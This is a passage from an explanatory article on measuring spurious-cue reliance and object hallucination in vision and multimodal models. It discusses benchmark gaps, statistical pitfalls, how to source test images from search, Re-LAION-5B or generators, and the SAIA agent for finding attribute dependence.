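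|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 / 10.6 | 11.9 / 8.3 | 12.6 / 9.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 16.0 / 8.4 | 15.7 / 8.4 | 13.2 / 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.8 / 8.6 | 17.7 / 9.4 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 / 8.7 | 6.7 / 5.0 | 5.9 / 5.3 |

Sixteen random orders are a reasonable substitute for up to 32 overlapping cues. If the researchers had used 32, the random gaps would have been about 17% larger. Almost every measured gap would still exceed the random one, but Qwen2-VL's 5.9-point gap on HardImageNet would fall below a random gap of about 6.2 points.

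The baseline therefore shows that SpurLens finds more than noise on average. But the measured gaps tend to be too large, because picking the cue with the largest gap favors cues whose gaps chance has inflated. The chance error in the winning gap can't exceed the largest chance error among the candidates, so the average overstatement is at most about as large as the random gap. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, the true average gap for the chosen cues is thus somewhere between 10 and 20 points. It is near 20 if one cue in each class is much stronger than the rest, and near 10 if many cues are about equally strong.

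Qwen 3.5 has no random baseline. The formula above, applied to 16 orders and the midpoint of each model's two accuracies, comes within about half a point of the other four COCO baselines. It gives a baseline of about 7 points for Qwen 3.5, so the measured gap of 10.5 points probably includes a real, though possibly small, effect.

An average baseline also doesn't confirm any particular cue. Storm drains ranked first among the cues for hydrants with all five models, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all five were tested on the same photographs. If the hundred pictures without storm drains included unusually difficult hydrants, every model would have done worse on them. A researcher who can't collect new pictures can choose the cue on half of the photographs and measure its gap on the other half.

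### Lapel pins and mustard

A gap that recurs on new photographs may still have little to do with the cue. For three of the five models, the strongest cue for a tie was a lapel pin, with gaps of 18 to 33 points. But lapel pins are visible only in fairly close photographs, so the pictures without one will include many ties as small as the bus drivers', and a model that had never associated pins with ties would show the same gap.

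Hosseini and colleagues tried to remove the gaps by changing the question. One version named the strongest cue and told the model not to rely on it. On HardImageNet, this changed Llama 3.2's gap from 10.4 points to 9.6, and Qwen2-VL's from 6.2 to 8.1. They conclude that the reliance on cues is too deep for prompting to fix. That may be right, but the gaps could also remain because some objects are too small to see, which a warning wouldn't fix.

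Hallucination gaps aren't affected by the object's size, but they depend on whether it is really absent. The researchers dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from this part of the test because COCO's annotators had often left them unlabelled. The gaps also depend on how the object is defined. Llama 3.2's largest gap, 67.7 points, was for reporting a sandwich in pictures with mustard. The pictures came from COCO's food classes and had no sandwich label, so many of those with mustard presumably showed hot dogs, which COCO treats as a separate class. If a hot dog counts as a sandwich, answering "yes" for those pictures isn't a hallucination.

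Editing the object out of a photograph guarantees that it is gone and keeps the surroundings the same, but makes the picture unnatural. When Hosseini and colleagues deleted the parts of the input that contained the object, LLaVA 1.6 reported the missing object in 40.0% of COCO pictures with the cue, compared with 21.8% for natural photographs. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found still higher rates with its own controlled images. Its baseline, a version of LLaVA 1.6, reported absent objects in 56% to 65% of them. Because these rates differ so much between such similar models, they can't be taken as the frequency of the error in ordinary use.

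### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen2-VL all date from 2024, so the exact sizes of their gaps are now mainly of historical interest. Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, had the smallest gap and the fewest hallucinations on COCO. On ImageNet, however, it hallucinated in 18.8% of pictures with the cue and 1.9% of those without, the highest rates of the five models. The class-by-class results for HardImageNet also include GPT-5. Its accuracy on the gymnastic horizontal bar was 22.7 points lower without a foam pit in the picture, which is hard to attribute to chance. Its accuracy on dog sleds was 13.3 points lower without snow, but that could easily be chance, given that there were 50 images with snow and 50 without, and the cue was chosen from several.

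*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 124 generated scenes. Each scene contains an object that doesn't belong, and the researchers removed one that does, so a single picture tests both a missing cue and a missing object. GPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 85.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 88.5%, while two versions of the older LLaVA 1.5 scored 33% and 38%.

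The improvement is large, but these scores don't measure reliance on surroundings alone. Six of the ten questions about each scene include a remark meant to mislead the model, such as a claim to be certain that the object isn't there. The test also lacks the other two kinds of image, so it gives no performance gap. When Wang and colleagues cropped the pictures to the odd object or its immediate neighbours and asked a neutral question, GPT-5.2 still missed 12.5% of the objects. Cropping removed most of the scene, so some of the errors must have another cause, such as an object that is hard to identify even up close.

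*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes a way to choose absent objects without using the models' answers. It counts which objects usually appear together in a large set of photographs. For each picture, the models are then asked about the missing object that most often accompanies the ones shown. The models were accurate about objects that were present and about random absent ones, but less accurate about these likely companions. Because the choice of object doesn't depend on the models' answers, selection by error and the search for the largest gap can't have produced that difference. Unlabelled objects could still have contributed, since a likely companion is more often actually in the picture than a random object is.

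## Choosing a source: search engines, web-scale indexes and image generators

A researcher repeating these tests today can't use all of the same sources. People can still search Google Images for pictures of tench, but Google is closing the interface that lets programs collect them. LAION-5B, the image collection AdaVision used, is now available only in a revised form. An image generator makes searching unnecessary, though its pictures may differ from photographs in ways that affect the result.

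### Fewer ways to search by program

Collecting thousands of images requires an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send queries and receive the results. Google's *Custom Search JSON API*, which covers web and image search, costs $5 per 1,000 queries after the first 100 each day. It no longer accepts new customers and will stop serving existing ones on January 1, 2027.

According to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, new search engines built with Google's tools can cover at most 50 websites of the user's choice, and anyone who needs the whole web has to apply for access. Fifty sites are enough for many subjects, but the choice of sites can bias the result. If the photos of underwater tench come from diving sites and those of held tench from fishing sites, any difference in cameras or picture size between the sites becomes part of the performance gap.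 Taking both sets from the same sites is safer.

Microsoft closed its equivalent earlier, on August 11, 2025, according to its *Bing Search API retirement*, which recommends a service that lets AI agents search the web. That service is a poor substitute for collecting images because developers can't access the raw results, according to Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing Search*. PPC Land's *Microsoft Web IQ* (2026) reports that Microsoft launched another service, Web IQ, in June 2026. It covers images, but Microsoft offers it only to selected enterprise customers.

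This makes a collection like FOCUS, with its 37,000 search results, much harder to build. But a person can still save 120 pictures from an ordinary results page, which is enough for a test of the size that Plumb and colleagues ran.

Search results also vary between users. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Google may serve different results depending on signals about the user, so it used 1,000 queries typed by hand. Those were web searches, but image results may well vary too. For example, a search for "stop sign in snow" from Montreal may return many signs that read "ARRÊT". If a classifier fails on those, the cause could be the French word rather than the snow.

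The best protection against changing search results is to save the image files, along with the query, date, region and rank of each result. Another researcher can then run a model on the same files even if the search now returns different images. Sharing the files is less of a problem for photos of fish than for photos of faces, because the people shown haven't consented. Running the same query from a second region shows how much the measured accuracy depends on the search location.

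### LAION-5B after its withdrawal

LAION-5B was a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions, and contained no images itself. Its maker, the non-profit LAION, withdrew it on December 19, 2023, after Stanford researchers reported that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material (LAION, 2023).

The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, followed in August 2024. LAION (2024) matched the old links against lists of known illegal material and removed 2,236 of them, then used automatic filters to remove tens of millions more as a precaution. About 5.5 billion links remain. The dataset comes in two versions, one with stricter filtering of sexual content, and users must state their affiliation before downloading either.

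The links are available again, but searching them by image is harder than it was. LAION's *CLIP-Retrieval Update* (2023) introduced a public page for searching the collection with CLIP, along with an index that users could download to run the search themselves. When LAION withdrew the dataset, it also took down every derivative it knew of. The documentation of the search software, PyPI's *clip retrieval*, gives an address for LAION's hosted service, but that address predates the withdrawal and may no longer work, so a researcher should plan to run the search locally. Anyone who kept a copy of the old index should first delete the entries missing from Re-LAION-5B.

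*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) gives an idea of the computing needed to make a web-scale index. Ready-made indexes were available for searching two billion LAION images by appearance, but the researchers had to build their own to search by caption. Converting the captions to CLIP vectors took about two hours on 100 graphics processors, and building the index took another twelve hours on 128 processor cores. ClickHouse, a database company, publishes instructions for searching ready-made LAION vectors in one's own database.

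A text search of captions is enough to test a single hypothesis, for example for those that mention both "stop sign" and "snow". Shirali and Hardt's results favour this method.

Many of the links no longer work. The best recent figures come from DataComp, another very large list of web images. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) counted 1.12 billion valid links out of 1.39 billion, or 81%. By April 2026, *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) had tried 372 million DataComp links. Of these, 76% still led to a file, but only 40% gave a usable image, mainly because the project rejected images whose shorter side was under 256 pixels. A researcher who uses the same rule loses more images to it than to dead links, and the lost images may be mostly of one kind, such as thumbnails from old web pages.

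Dead links cause selection bias if the lost images differ from the surviving ones. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared the stored records of 1,000 lost and 1,000 surviving images. The lost images were slightly larger on average, contained more faces and matched their captions better. The effect on a test is probably small. If 24% of the images are gone and the model would have been ten points more accurate on them than on the rest, testing only on the surviving images understates its accuracy by 2.4 points. The performance gap changes even less if the comparison set has lost similar images.

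### Generated pictures among the results

Image generators have added a new kind of label noise to web searches. Generated pictures probably make up a larger share of the results for rare subjects, because there are fewer photographs of them. Photographs of tench under water are rarer than photographs of tench in an angler's hands, so the targeted image set may contain more generated pictures than the comparison set.

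Generated images can hide a blindspot or exaggerate it. Suppose a model is 99% accurate on photographs of people holding tench and 80% accurate on real photographs of tench under water, a gap of 19 points, but 30% of the underwater pictures collected are generated. If the generated fish are large, sharp and side-on, and the model recognises 98% of them, the measured gap shrinks to less than 14 points. If they look more like carp and the model labels only 20% of them as tench, the gap grows to 37 points.

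Checking for generated pictures by eye may not help much. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures into real and generated ones. They were right 54% of the time, and practice helped little. If 20 of 100 pictures are generated and a checker judges 54% of each kind correctly, discarding everything that looks generated removes about 11 generated pictures and 37 real ones. That is nearly half the collection, yet the generated share falls only from 20% to about 18%. However, Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, and participants spent about seven seconds on each. Someone who knows where a tench's fins belong and takes longer would probably do better.

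Some generators mark their files as AI-made, but a screenshot removes the mark, so a missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture is real. The picture's date is better evidence. Generators that turn text into convincing pictures became widely available in 2022, so a photograph from before then is almost certainly real. Re-LAION-5B contains no links newer than September 2022.

The image at a link can change. To catch such changes, LAION uses MD5 hashes, digital fingerprints that it computed for all the images in early 2023. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since then. The check also rejects good images that the website has merely recompressed.

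For links from elsewhere, the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, can show that an address existed before 2022. But in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the archive had dates for only 22.7% of one million image addresses from a web-scale collection. A search engine's own date filter covers more pictures, but it may use the date of the page rather than the picture.

### Pictures the model has already seen

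Old photographs carry a different risk because the model may have trained on them, as with the tench from Google Images. CLIP's training pictures, like ImageNet's, came from the web. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for image-text pairs matching about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each, about 400 million in all. With so many queries, the training set may well include photographs of fairly obscure fish.

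Overlap with the training data can hide a blindspot because training raises accuracy most on the images the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on new pictures of ordinary tench and 70% accurate on new pictures of tench under water. On pictures from its training set, the figures are 99% and 95%. If 30% of each test set comes from the training set, the measured accuracies are 96.2% and 77.5%. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 18.7, so a test with a 20-point threshold misses the blindspot, even though the overlap is the same in both sets.

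The effect is probably weaker for a model such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions instead of class labels. The caption of an underwater photograph might not mention the fish.

If a classifier was trained only on ImageNet, testers can avoid both its training images and generated images by selecting photographs by date. The standard version of ImageNet dates from 2012, so photographs taken between 2013 and 2021 postdate it and predate modern image generators. Photo-sharing sites such as Flickr record upload dates, which makes this range easy to search. No such range exists for a multimodal model whose training data run to 2025. Its testers have to use older photographs that the model may have seen, use newer pictures that may be generated, or take new photographs themselves.

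A near-duplicate check can remove some of the overlap. The simplest kind compares file fingerprints, but changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint. A more tolerant check uses CLIP or a similar model to turn each picture into a vector, then flags pairs whose vectors are very close. This catches most resized and lightly cropped copies, but no cutoff works for every picture. Two different photographs of tench in murky green water may have closer vectors than a photograph and a tight crop of it. A strict cutoff would miss the crop, while a loose one would discard new photographs that merely resemble training images, and those may be the easy ones to classify.

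For an ImageNet class, a person can make the final decision about whether any of the new pictures were in the training set. The training set has at most 1,300 pictures per class, so a program can find the closest one to each of the 40 new pictures, and somebody can check the 40 pairs in a few minutes. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for the original CLIP, because the company never released the training data. One indirect test is to split the new pictures by date. If the model is clearly more accurate on pictures from before its training ended, overlap is a possible explanation, though the older pictures may also differ in other ways.

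Duplicates among the collected images make a sample look larger than it is. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B, or about 12%. LAION's search software removes near-identical results by default, but a researcher who samples from the captions has to remove them separately.

### Making the pictures instead

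A newly generated picture can't have been in the classifier's training data, although the generator may have been trained on the same photographs. Generators can also produce scenes that are rare on the web, such as a tench lying on grass, and can make as many pictures as a test needs.

Early work used image generators both to find blindspots and to test them. Wiles and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of a class, grouped the ones a classifier got wrong, and captioned the groups to describe possible failures. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) taught a generator a special word for each ImageNet class, so that its pictures would look more like ImageNet's, and combined the word with phrases such as "in the snow".

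*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, a newer system that uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to automate the whole cycle of hypothesis and test. SAIA looks for attributes that raise or lower a vision model's score for an object when that object is present in every image. It can fetch the highest-scoring ImageNet photographs, generate pictures, edit existing ones and run the vision model on the results. After several experiments it produces a conclusion, for example that the model gives higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings.

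SAIA then tests this conclusion on new pictures. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for teddy bears in educational settings and ten for teddy bears elsewhere, varying the other details. An image generator makes a picture from each prompt, and the vision model scores the pictures. If the average scores of the two groups aren't far enough apart, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts another round. In the teddy bear example, the high scores depended on a child playing with the bear, not on the classroom. SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds and runs ten at most. Ten rounds cost about $3.

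### How often the agent was right

Nobody knows everything a real model relies on, so Li and colleagues built 130 models with known weaknesses of 18 types. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that checks for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. When the object is present but the attribute is missing, the combined model lowers the detector's score. This penalty had a severe version and a milder one.

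The main measure was how well a conclusion predicted which of 20 generated pictures would score high and which would score low. SAIA's conclusions improved over the rounds and ended up predicting scores better than those from three other methods. One was MAIA, an earlier agent that runs experiments but doesn't test its final conclusion. Another ran ten such agents and kept the best answer, so SAIA's advantage doesn't come only from having more attempts.

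SAIA's advantage was modest when GPT-4 compared each method's conclusion with the true weakness. For the models with the severe penalty, GPT-4 judged SAIA's conclusion closer to the truth in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the rival method, where 50% would be a tie. SAIA also did worse on weaknesses that run against stereotype, such as an apron detector that works better on men. The language model's learned associations may have steered SAIA towards more familiar explanations.

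Weaknesses that involved two attributes were harder to identify. When a model required both attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in four of five cases and MAIA in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five. For a detector that favoured benches that were either wooden or on a beach, SAIA's answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which fits many of the high-scoring pictures but names neither attribute exactly. The benchmark models' weaknesses are also likely to be cleaner than a trained network's, much like the planted slices on which Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino.

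SAIA's own check isn't a final test of a hypothesis, because SAIA can try again when a conclusion fails. A conclusion that predicts each picture no better than chance still has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 right. Over ten rounds of such conclusions, the chance that at least one does so is 19%. Using new pictures each round avoids the error of testing on the images used for the search, but repeated tries are still a version of picking the largest of many gaps. Testing the final conclusion on one more set of pictures, generated after SAIA has finished, would correct this.

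### When the generator ignores the prompt

Generators don't always draw what the prompt describes. Li and colleagues found that their generator nearly always drew a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. A researcher who suspects that a classifier recognises ties better on men, but prompts only for "a person", will get almost no images of women for comparison.

SAIA handled such faults fairly well. When the researchers replaced half of its prompts with blank ones, it detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and then often edited a real photograph instead. When they biased the generator towards men or women to varying degrees, SAIA still found that a tie detector was biased towards men, but it needed more rounds when the generator was too.

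A fixed set of generated pictures has no agent to notice these errors, so it needs the same blind check as a web collection. Pictures that should have no classroom but still show a blackboard shrink the gap, as the planes on a runway do. SAIA's instructions also require it to use "replace" and never "remove" in its requests to the editing program, which suggests that image editors, like CLIP, have trouble with absence.

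Image generators can get the details of an object wrong, and these errors are harder to spot when the object is unfamiliar. Most people can recognise a badly drawn fire hydrant, but few would notice a "tench" with the scales of a carp. An expert has to check generated images of unusual species or machines.

### Do generated and real images agree?

Li and colleagues repeated some of SAIA's tests on real photographs. They used CLIP's similarity scores for phrases such as "a picture of a scientist" and the scores of YOLOv8, an object detector for self-driving cars. The average scores with and without the attribute that SAIA had identified were:

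| Model and object | Generated images | Difference | Real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.07 | 0.42 |

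They regard this as strong evidence that generated and real images agree. The differences have the same direction in all five cases, but not the same size. For CLIP, they are smaller on real images, and the wine glass difference could be almost entirely due to rounding. For YOLOv8, they are larger on real images, twice as large for pedestrians and five times as large for bikers.

The real photographs may be misleading too. SAIA concluded that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. But real pedestrians away from a crosswalk may also be further from the camera or half hidden by parked cars, which would lower their scores even if crosswalks had no effect. A generator tends to put a person in full view with or without a crosswalk, so the generated images may give a better estimate of the crosswalk's effect. The real photographs give a better idea of how often the detector will miss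 people away from crosswalks.

The scores also can't show whether a dependence is a fault. SAIA found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, but a person would struggle to identify a teacher in a photograph if the classroom weren't visible.

Generated images can even change which model looks best. MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-wise Spurious Feature Generation*, trained a generator to imitate pictures from Spurious ImageNet, such as flowers that classifiers mistake for hummingbirds. They made 75 new pictures for each of six classes and ran four classifiers on them. Averaged over the six classes, the share of pictures that misled each classifier was:

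| Classifier | Spurious ImageNet | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 65% | 86% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 69% | 83% |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist small changes | 84% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 | 58% | 92% |

ViT-B/16 was misled least often by the real photographs and most often by the generated ones. The choice of examples probably explains part of the increase, because the generator learned each class from six photographs that had misled all four classifiers. So the 92%, like the error rates on Spurious ImageNet, doesn't show how often ViT-B/16 would make these mistakes on ordinary pictures. The generated pictures also looked less natural. In ratings by ten people, they received the highest possible rating 20% of the time, compared with 46% for real ones.

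MaungMaung and colleagues also asked for the same flowers on a beach or in a market. The pictures that clearly showed the new setting no longer misled the classifiers consistently. Asking for one change had altered something else that the classifiers relied on, so even with generated images, a tester can't fully control a single attribute.

Generated pictures are therefore best for choosing between explanations, and real photographs for measuring the gap. Even a few photographs help. Suppose a model recognises 95% of generated tench on grass and 65% of generated tench under water, but the web supplies only ten usable photographs of tench under water. If the model gets six right, its true accuracy on such photographs could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. That range is too wide to measure the gap, but the result makes it very unlikely that the weakness exists only in the generator's pictures.
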